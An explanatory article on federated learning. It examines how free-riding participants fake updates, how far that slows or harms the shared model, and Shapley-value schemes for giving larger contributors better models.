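# Collaborative fairness in federated learning: why free-riders receive the same model as contributors

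## How federated learning gives every participant the same model

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model across several parties without gathering their data in one place. Each party, such as a hospital that is not allowed to pool its patients' scans or a phone that holds private messages, trains the model on its own data. It sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them with the changes from the other parties. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), which proposed the method for mobile devices. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) lists Google's Gboard and Apple's QuickType keyboards among the products using it, along with proposed uses in reinsurance, drug discovery and medical imaging.

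In standard federated learning, every participant receives the same final model because of how the training works. A hospital with fifty thousand clear scans and a clinic with two hundred blurred ones end up with identical copies, and so does a participant that has no data and sends invented numbers. Some researchers want participants who contribute more to receive better models, while others defend giving everyone the same one.

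### Models, training and updates

A model of this kind is a fixed arrangement of arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. An image model, for example, takes a list of pixel brightnesses, multiplies and adds, and outputs a score for each possible label. McMahan and colleagues trained one model with 199,210 parameters to read handwritten digits and another with 4,950,544 to predict the next word in a sentence. The arrangement stays the same throughout training, so everything the model has learned is stored in the parameter values, and anyone who has those values has the model. At the usual four bytes per number, the digit reader takes up less than a megabyte.

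Training adjusts the model's parameters. For each batch of labelled examples, a program computes the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answers are, and then the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each parameter increased. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In local training, each participant does this on its own machines with its own data.

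The update is the parameters after local training minus the parameters before it. Many papers call the update a gradient, because after a single step the two differ only in sign and scale. Some systems send the full list of new parameters instead, which is equivalent because the server knows where the participant started. Either way, the participant sends one number for each model parameter, and nothing in the list's format shows whether it came from honest training or a random number generator.

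### One round of federated averaging

McMahan and colleagues called their rule for combining updates federated averaging, or FedAvg, and it remains the standard one. A round goes like this:

1. The server picks the participants for the round. McMahan and colleagues mostly used one in ten.
2. It sends each of them the current global model, the single shared list of parameters.
3. Each participant trains that model on its own data, for example in five passes through batches of 50 examples.
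4. Each sends back its result.
5. The server averages the results, giving more weight to participants with more data. The average becomes the new global model, and the next round begins.

In symbols, the averaging step is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

where $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the list of parameters that participant $k$ returns, $n_k$ is the number of training examples it has, and $n$ is the total over the $K$ participants in the average. Suppose that three hospitals have 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 scans, and that for one particular parameter they return the values 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. The new value is 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.10, or 0.43. The server repeats the sum for every parameter in the list.

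Averaging the parameters of two neural networks often produces an unusable model. McMahan and colleagues trained two networks to recognize digits, each on a separate set of 600 examples. The average was far worse than either network when the two had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, it had a lower loss on the full training set than the better of the two. The server therefore has to send participants the same starting model in the second step of every round, or the averaging breaks down. As a result, participants hold the model long before it is finished. On a set of small photographs in ten categories, training took 2,000 rounds to reach 85% accuracy, and a participant picked near the end would have received an almost complete model before sending anything back.

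Participants can manipulate their weights because the server never sees the data and takes $n_k$ from each participant's own declaration. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) describes how a participant with very little data can claim an ordinary amount, or one with an ordinary amount can claim far more. If the third hospital above declared 9,000 scans instead of 1,000, its weight would go from a tenth to a half, and the averaged parameter would drop from 0.43 to 0.28.

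In *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) simulated a milder lie, with 100 participants, ten of them training in each round, and one declaring three times its real amount of data. The global model's accuracy on the same ten-category photographs fell by 2.58 percentage points under FedAvg and by between 3.2 and 3.79 points under three related methods. The simulation shows that declared amounts can affect the global model's accuracy, but it is weak evidence about a participant with no data, because the exaggerating participant did train on real data.

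The original design did not try to police this. McMahan and colleagues put participants that send corrupted updates outside the scope of their work. They also pointed out that the server can average updates without knowing who sent them, so updates could arrive through an anonymising network, and that it has no reason to store an update after applying it. Both practices help protect privacy, but they also leave the server with no record of who contributed what.

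### Phones and organisations

Researchers divide federated learning into two settings. In cross-device training the participants are phones or other personal devices; in cross-silo training they are organisations, each with its own store of data. Huang, Huang and Liu (2022), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, put the number of organisations at usually no more than a hundred, and Avent and colleagues list further differences:

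| | Cross-silo | Cross-device |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Typically 2 to 100 organisations | Up to 10 billion devices |
| Identity | The server can address each participant by name | The server has no identifiers for participants |
| Attendance | Each may train in every round | Each will probably train only once |
| Reliability | Nearly always available | 5% or more drop out of a round |

Giving every participant the same model causes few problems when the participants are phones. The company that runs the server decides what to train, tests the result and ships it in a software release, and the owner of one phone loses nothing when a stranger's keyboard improves too. Avent and colleagues count it as an advantage that a single model can serve devices with no data of their own. The server also could not easily reward a phone for its past contributions, because it will probably contact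 that phone only once and cannot tell it from the others.

Organisations in cross-silo training may compete with each other, and they take part to get the model. They are also identifiable and return round after round, so a server could in principle track what each one contributes. Most of the debate about who should receive what therefore concerns this setting.

Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people who build, study or use cross-silo federated learning systems. They found that existing networks ask for roughly equal contributions when participants join and then share the final model with everyone. Contracts governed all the projects, with terms on the data expected, access to the model and penalties for violations. The hospitals and banks that now train together have therefore mostly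 avoided giving the same model to unequal contributors by choosing partners of similar size.

### Three participants, one model

In a standard example from *How to Democratise and Protect AI* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2020), three parties train through a server. A is honest and has a model that reaches 90% accuracy on A's data alone. B, also honest, has one that reaches 80% on its own data. C has no data and no model. Whenever it is C's turn to upload, it sends random or carefully crafted gradients. At the end, all three parties have the same global model.

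The example gives no accuracy for the final model. If it were 93%, A would have gained three percentage points and B thirteen, while C would have received a working model without contributing anything. In interviews, Kuo and colleagues heard complaints about a less extreme version of this imbalance, in which benefits are often inversely related to contributions because the participants with the least or poorest data have the most room to improve.

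B also gains more from the arrangement than A, but it trained on real data and sent the resulting updates. Here, a free-rider is a participant that, in order to receive the model, sends updates it did not obtain by training on data, and only C fits that description. Avent and colleagues use the term "free-rider problem" more broadly, for competitors who merely contribute less and get the same model anyway, which would include B. The distinction matters in practice because a remedy aimed at C may also penalize B.

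Lyu and colleagues claim that C's uploads don't harm the training, although they stipulate this in the example and offer no measurement of it. They also claim that existing frameworks, which are built to produce a shared model more accurate than any participant's own, can no longer verify what each participant contributed. Publishing every gradient might restore fairness, they argue, but they consider the loss of privacy highly undesirable because gradients can reveal the data behind them. If these claims are right, C does no visible damage and can't be identified without putting A's and B's data at risk.

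### Free-riding and public goods

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives three conditions for free riding: what each member of a group receives depends mainly on the contributions of others, a member probably loses more by contributing than that contribution brings back, and one member's choice has little effect on what the rest do. Under those conditions, each member does better by leaving the work to the others. Sometimes nobody contributes and the good is never produced. In other cases, enough members contribute to produce it, and the rest benefit without contributing.

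The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of a local radio station that costs 150 to set up and that Bob and Sally would each value at 100. If they split the cost, each gains 25. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. If neither pays, both get zero. Each is better off not paying, whatever the other does, so the station is never set up, although both would have preferred to split the cost.

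Chen, Hu and Jiang (2022) applied this reasoning to federated learning in *Social Welfare Maximization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*. In their model, each organisation chooses how many rounds to train in and sends a list of zeros in the others. Its income depends on the quality of the global model, and so on the total training that everyone does, while its computing bill depends only on its own training. They proved that if each organisation, training by itself, would spend more than the resulting model is worth to it, every organisation's best choice is never to train. The organisations would be better off as a group if they all trained in every round, provided that the finished model is worth more than it costs.

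The proof relies on a strong condition, which fits small organisations whose own data would never yield a model worth having. It fits A badly, because a company that reaches 90% by itself probably finds training worth the expense and would do it anyway. If the group includes participants like A, the more likely outcome is that a model gets trained and others free-ride on it.

Chen and colleagues call the global model a public good, a term economists reserve for goods that are both non-rival and non-excludable. A good is non-rival if one person's use leaves as much for everyone else, and non-excludable if nobody can keep others from using it. Street lighting is both. A film in a cinema is non-rival, but the cinema can turn away people without tickets, so economists call it a club good.

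A trained model is non-rival, since copying a list of numbers takes nothing from the original. It is also technically excludable, because whoever runs the server could decline to send the model to C, or could send C a worse one. This makes the global model closer to the film than to the street light. It behaves as a public good among the participants only because the equal-model rule requires the server to send it to all of them. Excludability often depends on rules and technology. Radio broadcasts, for example, were open to anyone with a receiver until digital technology made it easy to shut out listeners who had not paid.

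FedAvg gives the chosen participants the current model in every round because averaging needs a common starting point. Withholding only the final model would therefore leave C with the one before it. To give C a weaker model, an operator would have to intervene during training. C would then start from a different model than A, and the operator would have to rethink the averaging.

### Different senses of "fairness"

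The idea that A should get more than C is called collaborative fairness. Lyu, Xu and Wang (2020), in *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning*, define it as giving a participant with a high contribution a better-performing model than one with a low contribution. They estimate each participant's contribution by its standalone accuracy, which is the accuracy it reaches by training alone, and measure fairness as the correlation between the participants' standalone accuracies and the accuracies of the models they finally receive. A value near 1 means that rewards follow contributions closely, and a negative value means that weaker contributors tended to receive better models. The correlation is undefined when everyone receives the same model, because the formula divides by the spread of the final accuracies, which is then zero. To score FedAvg, Lyu, Xu and Wang had to make participants upload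 and download in turn, so that their models differed slightly.

Most research on fairness in machine learning is about whether a model treats groups of people equally, not about collaborative fairness. Rafi, Noor and colleagues (2023) call this group fairness in their survey, *Fairness and Privacy-Preserving in Federated Learning*, and give gender, race and ethnicity as the usual attributes. If several banks train a credit model that wrongly turns down more applicants from one ethnic group, the model is unfair to that group whether all the banks receive it or only the largest contributor does.

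"Fairness" can also mean similar accuracy for every participant, which identical models do not guarantee. One global model might be right 95% of the time on one hospital's patients and 80% on another's, because the scanners and the patients differ. Much work in federated learning tries to narrow such gaps. Collaborative fairness would instead deliberately create a gap between A and C in the three-party example, so a method that raised C's accuracy to A's would achieve similar accuracy but fail at collaborative fairness.

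## Why an invented update barely changes the shared model

In the three-party example, Lyu, Li and colleagues assume that C's invented updates don't harm training. The averaging formula largely supports this assumption, but the effect depends on which numbers C invents and how much weight the server gives them.

### Simple ways to fake an update

C's easiest option is to return the global model unchanged, which makes its update a list of zeros. Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2021), in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, call this plain free-riding. A server can detect the copy by subtracting the model it sent from the one it received, so a free-rider has a reason to disguise it.

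C could add a small random number to every parameter before returning the model. Honest updates also have a random component because participants train on randomly drawn batches, and noise of the right size resembles that component.

C could also submit the last change in the global model as its own update, by subtracting the previous round's model from the current one. *Free-riders in Federated Learning* (Lin, Du and Liu, 2019), the first paper on the subject, showed that under plain averaging this difference equals the average of all the updates from the round before. After the first few rounds the model changes little from one round to the next, so the old average looks much like a current update.

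The methods for faking updates have not changed much since. In *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns*, Nakamura (2026) tested a detector against five kinds of fake update, each made from random noise, material from earlier global models or both. One adds noise to the resent change so that two free-riders do not submit identical updates.

### Shorter steps to the same place

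The effect of an unchanged copy follows directly from the FedAvg formula. Let $s$ be the free-riders' share of the total weight, and let $h_{t+1}$ be the weighted average of the honest participants' results alone. The server then computes

$$w_{t+1} = (1-s)\,h_{t+1} + s\,w_t = w_t + (1-s)\,(h_{t+1} - w_t)$$

The new model moves from the old one toward the honest average, but covers only the fraction $1-s$ of the distance. Suppose the global model started the round with a value of 0.30 for the parameter that averaged 0.43 across the three hospitals. A fourth participant returns 0.30 and declares 5,000 scans, which gives it a third of the weight ($s = 1/3$). The new value is 2/3 × 0.43 + 1/3 × 0.30, or about 0.387, so the parameter moves by 0.087 instead of 0.13.

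The shorter steps lead to the same final model. Training stops when $w_{t+1}$ equals $w_t$, and if $s$ is below 1, the equation then requires $h_{t+1}$ to equal $w_t$ too. A group without free-riders stops under the same condition, which holds when the honest participants' updates cancel out. The model stays permanently at its random starting values only if every participant is a free-rider.

Free-riders do increase the number of rounds. Suppose that in each round the honest participants move a parameter halfway to its best value. If the error at the start of a round is $e$, the honest average has an error of $e/2$ and the unchanged copy still has an error of $e$. Weighted together, they leave

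$$(1-s)\,\frac{e}{2} + s\,e = \frac{1+s}{2}\,e$$

The error halves every round without a free-rider, but falls to two-thirds of its previous value each round when a free-rider holds a third of the weight.

| Free-riders' share of the weight | Error left after each round | Error left after ten rounds | Rounds until the error is below a thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.001 | 10 |
| One sixth | 0.58 | 0.005 | 13 |
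| One third | 0.67 | 0.017 | 18 |
| One half | 0.75 | 0.056 | 25 |
| Nine tenths | 0.95 | 0.599 | 135 |

If one free-rider holds a third of the weight, the group can make up the lost progress with eight more rounds of training. If the free-rider holds nine tenths, the group needs more than thirteen times as many rounds as an honest group, and a project with a fixed budget will probably stop long before then.

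Each participant's share of the weight depends on how much data it declares, so a free-rider that claims a small amount hardly slows the training, but one that claims a very large amount can nearly halt it. Nakamura avoids this by averaging all participants equally, which gives one free-rider among ten a tenth of the weight however much data it claims.

Resending the global model's last change slows training less than returning an unchanged copy, because that change usually points toward the best value. In the same example, with a third of the weight held by the free-rider, each round leaves about 0.58 of the error on average instead of 0.67, although the parameter overshoots its best value before returning. Mathematically, this works like momentum, a standard training technique that adds a fraction of the previous step to the next one. Once the model stops changing, there is no change to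 resend, so the model again settles where honest updates alone would have taken it.

### The convergence theorem

Fraboni and colleagues proved a general version of this result. They compared training with a group of honest participants to training with the same group plus free-riders. As the number of rounds grows, the expected difference between the two global models goes to zero. The theorem holds for one or several free-riders, whether they return the global model unchanged or add noise to it. It also covers FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that penalizes the distance between each participant's local model and the global one.

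The proof assumes that each honest participant's loss is quadratic near its lowest point, so plotting the loss against any one parameter gives a parabola. Local training then moves the parameter a fixed fraction of the way to that participant's best value, as in the example above. The proof also treats the parameters one at a time and assumes that the random batches produce normally distributed noise and that honest training converges.

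These conditions fit the last stage of training better than the first. A neural network's loss has many valleys, and a parabola describes the bottom of one of them. Shorter steps or added noise early in training could send the model into a different valley, and the theorem does not cover that case.

Convergence in expectation is a statement about the average over many hypothetical runs. Any single pair of runs can still end in different places, and the variance measures how different. For one free-rider that adds noise of constant size, Fraboni and colleagues derive the limit

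$$\operatorname{Var} \to \frac{\left[\dfrac{1}{n^2}+\dfrac{1}{(n-n_F)^2}\right]\sum_{j}(n_j\rho_j)^2 \;+\; s^2\varphi^2}{1-(\epsilon+s)^2}$$

where $n$ is the total declared data, $n_F$ is the part that the free-rider declares, $s$ is $n_F/n$, and $n_j$ is the data of honest participant $j$. The remaining symbols have the following meanings:

- $\rho_j^2$ is the variance that random batches add to the value participant $j$ returns. It appears with two factors in the brackets because both runs have this noise. Two honest runs without any free-rider would differ for the same reason.
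- $\varphi^2$ is the variance of the free-rider's own noise. The server multiplies that noise by the free-rider's share before it enters the model, hence $s^2$. For an unchanged copy this term is zero.
- $\epsilon + s$ is the fraction of the error left after each round, or 2/3 in the example with a third of the weight. The closer it is to 1, the longer each disturbance lasts and the more disturbances pile up.

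If one free-rider has a third of the weight, its noise makes the parameter fluctuate with a standard deviation about 0.45 times that of the noise. If it has nine tenths of the weight, the ratio rises to 2.9. If 45 free-riders share those nine tenths and each draws its own noise, most of the noise cancels and the ratio falls to 0.43.

Fraboni and colleagues conclude that the variance always rises with the amount of data free-riders declare. This is right for the noise a free-rider adds, but the worked example contradicts it for the noise of honest training. If the honest average has a variance of 1 each round, the parameter's fluctuations settle at a variance of 1.33 without a free-rider and 0.80 when an unchanged copy holds a third of the weight, because the copy shortens each step and shorter steps smooth out more of the randomness. The published formula gives a higher total because it applies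 the slower rate of convergence even to the honest-only run, which has no free-riders. The experiments in the same paper fit the lower figure, since the loss had smaller peaks with free-riders than without them.

Noise that fades during training has no lasting effect on the shared model. Each disturbance shrinks every round by the same factor as any other error, so with a factor of 2/3, only 0.03% of it remains after twenty rounds. The model keeps fluctuating while new noise arrives, but its variance goes to zero if both the free-rider's noise and the honest participants' noise fade. Honest noise may not fade completely, because one global model rarely fits everyone's data perfectly and can keep moving around its resting point. A free-rider that imitated this remaining noise would cause small, permanent fluctuations.

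### Experiments with 1, 5 and 45 free-riders

To test the theory, Fraboni and colleagues trained models for groups of five honest participants on three kinds of data:

- handwritten digits, which they dealt out evenly in one version and in the other so that nobody had more than four of the ten digits
- the ten-category photographs, with 10,000 training images per participant
- the works of Shakespeare, from which the model learned to predict the next character.

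The researchers then added 1, 5 or 45 free-riders. Each claimed to have as much data as the average honest participant, so together the free-riders held about a sixth, half or nine tenths of the total weight. Some returned the global model unchanged. Others added fading noise to it, either about as large as the first change in the global model or three times that. For comparison, the researchers trained the honest group alone 30 times from different starting parameters to see how much its accuracy varied by chance.

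On the Shakespeare task, final accuracy stayed within that chance variation for every type of fake update and every number of free-riders, but the loss fell more slowly. When free-riders held half the weight, it fell slightly more slowly than in honest training and still converged within the planned number of rounds. When they held nine tenths, it fell too slowly to reach its optimum in any reasonable number of rounds. The other tasks gave similar results.

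Accuracy held up at nine tenths because honest training had reached the same accuracy early on. The later rounds lowered the loss without improving the predictions. Loss can keep falling after the top-ranked answers stop changing because it also measures how much probability a model gives to the right answer. The accuracy result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and it might not hold for a task where predictions keep improving until the last round.

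The five honest participants and their data were the same in every run, so any change in speed or accuracy came from the updates the free-riders sent.

### How far "unaffected" is true

In practice, a group usually stops training after a set number of rounds or when its budget runs out, before the model has stopped changing, so a slower run produces a worse model. In the worked example, the error after ten rounds is seventeen times as large when a free-rider has a third of the weight. If the group trains for longer instead, the honest participants have to do the extra computing. Recasens, Horváth and colleagues (2024) emphasize this extra time and computing in *FRIDA*. They trained a network on the ten-category photographs in a ten-participant setting with 0, 1, 3 and 5 free-riders, and found that training converged more slowly when free-riders were present.

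Several recent surveys go further and report that free-riders damage the model itself. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya (2025), in *Incentive-Based Federated Learning*, write that training usually converges with free-riders present but that they still degrade the global model, though they give no measurement of this. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) similarly says that free-riders reduce accuracy through noise, and that even returning the same parameters every time can degrade performance. Both descriptions are compatible with the theorem if they refer to a model after a fixed number of rounds or to one with constant noise in it, but they are hard to reconcile with it if they mean that unchanged copies permanently lower the quality that honest participants can reach.

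The most detailed accuracy figures for an undefended system are older. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Defense Against Free-rider Attack*, trained models with ten participants, of whom one, three, five or nine were free-riders. The table gives the best accuracy, in per cent, of the model that free-riders received under ordinary FedAvg on the ten-category photographs, with the data spread evenly:

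| Free-riders among ten participants | Received model plus noise | Last change resent | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6 | 86.5 | 44.8 |
| 3 | 84.1 | 84.9 | 10.6 |
| 5 | 80.0 | 82.6 | 11.4 |
| 9 | 45.5 | 66.0 | 10.7 |

When free-riders sent noise or sent an earlier change again, three among ten participants did little damage. Five lowered accuracy by about four percentage points compared with one, and nine lowered it far more. On the easier task of recognising handwritten digits, accuracy when free-riders sent a noisy copy fell only from 98.3% with one free-rider to 89.2% with nine.

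The total stayed at ten, so each additional free-rider replaced an honest participant, and in the last row a single participant did all the training. Part of the drop at nine free-riders must come from slow training, since the run lasted 80 rounds and the worked example would need 135. Another part probably comes from the missing participants' data. The comparison has no run with ten honest participants, so it cannot show the effect of the first free-rider.

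The random numbers lowered accuracy much more than the other fakes did. With one free-rider in ten, accuracy was about half as high, and with three it was close to the 10% that guessing would give. Chen, Li and colleagues drew these numbers from a range within 0.001 of zero. Changes that small to the received model would have been nearly harmless, so the server probably averaged the numbers in as if they were the free-rider's complete model. A participant that returns values near zero for all its parameters, and holds a tenth of the weight, shrinks the global model by about a tenth every round. The assumption that C does no harm therefore holds only if its invented update stays close to the model it received.

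Nakamura's 2026 measurements come closer to isolating the effect of the missing data. On the same photographs, accuracy was 90.3% with ten honest participants. In another run, one of the ten stopped training after two rounds and sent fake updates instead, while the server excluded every participant that its detector flagged. Accuracy in that run was 89.7%. The detector caught almost all the fakes, so the difference mostly reflects the loss of one participant's data. Even that loss is uncertain, because accuracy varied by around half a percentage point between repeated runs. On a table of census records, accuracy was about one percentage point higher with the free-rider, but random variation on that task was much larger than that.

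Losing one participant's data probably did little harm to the shared model here because the other nine still held many similar photographs. The harm could be much greater if the free-rider were the only hospital with scans of a rare disease, and extra rounds of training would not make up for the missing scans.

Whether there is any such loss depends on why a participant free-rides. Recasens and colleagues distinguish anonymous free-riders, which have neither data nor computing power, from selfish ones, which have both but choose not to use them. C is anonymous in this sense, and expelling it would add no training examples. But if A stopped training and sent unchanged copies, the group would lose the data behind its 90% model. The theorem of Fraboni and colleagues leaves out this loss because it compares a group that includes a free-rider with the same group without it. A fuller comparison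 would be with the model the group could have trained if the free-rider had taken part honestly. For a selfish free-rider, that model may be considerably better.

### Free-riding and sabotage

Unlike a free-rider, who wants a good model, a saboteur tries to damage it, which researchers call poisoning. *GShield* (2025) defines poisoning as an attempt to degrade the global model's performance or integrity through corrupted training data or manipulated updates. Some saboteurs try to lower overall accuracy, while others try to cause particular mistakes and leave the rest of the model intact. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) gives the example of a small patch added to an image as a hidden trigger.

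A saboteur can also shift the value at which a parameter settles, whereas a participant who returns an unchanged copy does not. If a participant with a third of the weight returns the same wrong value every round, and the honest participants again move halfway to the best value, the parameter settles midway between the best value and the saboteur's.

A saboteur can also send updates that lead away from the optimum, an attack described in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*. In the worked example, a saboteur with a third of the weight could stop all progress by sending the reverse of the honest update at twice the size. A larger reversed update would make the error grow from round to round. A free-rider with the same weight slows progress but cannot stop it.

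Papers use the term "free-rider" somewhat differently. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, lists free-riders under a separate heading, as participants who provide no meaningful updates and leave most of the training to others. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) uses the term more broadly, to include both participants that do not train and those that actively try to derail the process, although it leaves the malicious kind to research on robustness. Free-riders are better distinguished from malicious participants by their aim than by the damage they cause, because a clumsy free-rider that returns a random model can ruin the training unintentionally and end up with a useless model itself.

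The difference in aims affects which defences work. Fraboni and colleagues point out that defences against sabotage generally look for abnormal updates, while a free-rider's update is designed to stay close to the global model. A server might still be able to recognise such updates in other ways.

Because a free-rider wants the finished model, it has a reason to keep its fake updates mild and claim only a modest amount of data, but this does not limit how many participants free-ride. Nakamura assumes that free-riders are always a minority, since a model trained mostly by free-riders would be unlikely to improve, which would defeat their purpose. This is true of free-riders as a group, but each decides separately and can face the same public-goods problem as the organisations in Chen, Hu and Jiang's model.

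## The case for giving better models to those who contribute more

Giving a free-rider the same model as everyone else can discourage honest participants from contributing, even if the free-rider does little harm to the model itself. Lyu, Xu and Wang give the example of several banks that want to train a credit model for small and medium-sized businesses. The largest bank has the most data. If every bank receives the same model, the large bank's records improve its competitors' lending decisions as much as its own, and it may lose market share to them. This gives it a reason to stay out, or to join and hold back its best data.

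In *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards*, Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2020) argue that a hospital or farm that has paid to collect its data will not give it away and risk its competitive edge. They argue that it will share the data if it can expect a better model than it could train alone, and a better one than participants with less valuable data receive.

Lyu, Xu and Wang also call the equal-model rule obviously unfair, which is a moral judgement about what the large bank deserves. The argument about incentives doesn't depend on that judgement. Someone who sees nothing wrong with a small bank's good luck could still accept unequal rewards if they were needed to get the large bank to take part.

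Sim, Zhang and colleagues give several reasons to reward participants with models rather than money. Hospitals mainly want better predictions. There may be no revenue to share, and if participants had to pay to join, some with valuable data could not afford it.

### The Shapley value of A, B and C

An operator has to measure contributions before it can reward them. The usual measure is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing what a group earns together. A participant's Shapley value is the value it adds when it joins the group, averaged over all the orders in which the participants could join.

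Suppose A, B and C are sorting images into ten equally common categories. Guessing gives 10% accuracy, so only accuracy above 10% counts as value. Alone, A reaches 90%, worth 80, and B reaches 80%, worth 70. Together they reach 94%, worth 84. C's contribution is worth 0 alone and adds nothing to any group.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 80 | 4 | 0 |
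| A, C, B | 80 | 4 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 80 | 4 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 14 | 70 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 14 | 70 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 14 | 70 | 0 |
| Average | 47 | 37 | 0 |

The averages add up to 84, the value of the joint model. In general, participant $i$ has the value

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left(v_{S_{\pi,i}\cup\{i\}} - v_{S_{\pi,i}}\right)$$

where $\pi$ runs over all orders of the $n$ participants, $S_{\pi,i}$ is the group already present when $i$ joins, and $v$ is the value of the model that a group can train.

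Simpler rules leave out part of what a participant contributes. An operator could reward each participant for what it achieves alone, but then a hospital with a few rare scans that everyone else lacks would get very little. Rewarding each one for what the group would lose if it left would give almost nothing to two hospitals with nearly identical data, because the group could spare either of them.

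Sim, Zhang and colleagues require a fair reward to meet four conditions, all of which the Shapley value satisfies:

- A participant that improves no group's model gets nothing.
- Two participants that improve every group's model equally get equal rewards.
- If one participant improves some group's model more than another does, and never improves one less, it gets more.
- A participant whose data become more useful to some group, while nothing else changes, gets more than before, unless it already has the best possible model.

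The calculation takes a lot of computation because it requires a model for every possible group of participants. Three participants form eight groups, counting the empty one, and twenty form more than a million. For an experiment with ten participants, Sim, Zhang and colleagues estimated the values from a random sample of the orders in which participants could join.

### When the reward is a copy

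A model is non-rival, so A can have the whole 84 without leaving less for B. A sum of money would have to be split, with 47 going to A and 37 to B. Nobody can receive more than 84, since that is the best model the data can produce, and there is no reason to give the top contributor less.

B's reward is less obvious. If A's reward rises from 47 to 84, proportional scaling raises B's from 37 to 37 × 84/47, or about 66. That corresponds to an accuracy of 76%, which is lower than the 80% B had before it joined, so B would do better to leave.

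Sim, Zhang and colleagues solve this by adding an exponent, $\rho$, between 0 and 1:

$$r_i = \left(\frac{\phi_i}{\phi^*}\right)^{\rho} v_N$$

Here $r_i$ is the value of the model that participant $i$ receives, $\phi^*$ is the largest Shapley value in the group, and $v_N$ is the value of the model trained on everyone's data. The top contributor always gets a model worth $v_N$. A smaller $\rho$ brings the values of the other participants' models closer to $v_N$ without changing their order.

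No participant ends up worse off than it was alone if

$$\rho \le \min_i \frac{\log(v_i/v_N)}{\log(\phi_i/\phi^*)}$$

The limit for B is log(70/84)/log(37/47), or about 0.76. The other two need no check, because A gets the full model whatever the exponent and C cannot do worse than it would alone. A similar condition ensures that no subset of participants would all gain by leaving to train together. In this example it gives the same limit, since B gains nothing by leaving with C.

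| $\rho$ | Value of B's model | B's accuracy | A's lead over B, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 76% | 18 |
| 0.76 | 70 | 80% | 14 |
| 0.53 | 74 | 84% | 10 |
| 0.25 | 79 | 89% | 5 |
| 0 | 84 | 94% | 0 |

The last column matters if A is the large bank and B is its rival. A was ten points ahead of B before they trained together. With $\rho$ between 0.53 and 0.76, B gets a better model than it had, and A's lead is at least as large as before. Under the equal-model rule, the lead disappears.

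C's reward is zero for any $\rho$ above 0 and the full 84 at $\rho = 0$. A low exponent therefore makes C's reward sensitive to small measurement errors. If the operator estimated C's Shapley value at 0.5 instead of 0, C would receive a model worth 27 at $\rho = 0.25$, but less than 3 at $\rho = 0.76$. The exponent also has to suit weak but honest participants. Strict proportionality can drive them away through what *Fair yet Asymptotically Equal Collaborative Learning* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2023) calls a "rich get richer" effect.

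Sim, Zhang and colleagues produce a model of exactly the right value for B by adding random noise to the labels of the other participants' data and leaving B's own data clean. B's model is worth 84 without noise, and adding more noise lowers its value towards the 70 that B could reach alone. B can't improve its reward by training on its own data again, because the model already reflects all the information in those data.

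They tested the scheme on simulated data and on two real datasets, one on the progress of diabetes in 442 patients and the other on Californian house prices. In one simulation, two participants each held a different half of the range of one input, and a third held the whole range. The Shapley values were close, at 29, 31 and 35, because the two halves were so useful to each other. All three participants gained from working together. On the real data, a participant's predictions got worse in about 15% of cases, even though its model had become more valuable by the scheme's measure.

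That measure is information gain, the reduction in uncertainty about the model's parameters. Sim, Zhang and colleagues chose it over accuracy on a validation set because participants may not agree on what the set should contain. One hospital might care most about predictions for women and another about those for young patients.

The scheme also relies on a trusted central party that collects everyone's raw data, which federated learning is designed to avoid. It assumes that participants are honest too, an assumption that free-riders violate.

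### A second rule that meets the conditions

In the classical theory, conditions like these make the Shapley value the only fair division, but they don't when rewards can be freely copied. In *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning*, Filter, Möller and Özçep (2025) replace the amount a participant adds with the percentage by which that participant improves the group's model. They prove that the resulting rewards meet the same conditions, though two are slightly weakened.

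The two rules can disagree widely. When A joins B, the model's value rises by 20%, from 70 to 84. When B joins A, it rises by 5%, from 80 to 84. Joining an empty group, or one containing only C, counts as zero because a percentage increase from zero is undefined. B's score is therefore a quarter of A's, and at $\rho = 1$ B receives a model worth 21 instead of 66. Keeping B at 70 would require lowering $\rho$ to 0.13.

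Filter and colleagues present their rule as more favourable to small contributors, and report that it was in a simulation with seven participants. It is much less favourable to B, because it gives no credit for what B can do alone. Their opening example is also backwards: they write that the ordinary Shapley value favours raising accuracy from 90% to 92% over raising it from 10% to 20%, although the second gain is larger. The proof doesn't depend on this example, and it leaves advocates of unequal rewards with a problem, because agreeing on the conditions does not decide whether B should get 66, 21 or something else.

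### Participants that pad their data

A participant can inflate information gain by submitting the same data twice. Suppose a group wants to estimate an average, and its initial uncertainty about that average is as large as the error in one measurement. The information gain from $n$ measurements is then $\tfrac12\ln(1+n)$, which is 2.31 for 100 measurements and 2.65 if a participant sends each of them twice. The gain rises even though the copies contain nothing new, because the formula counts each copy as a separate measurement.

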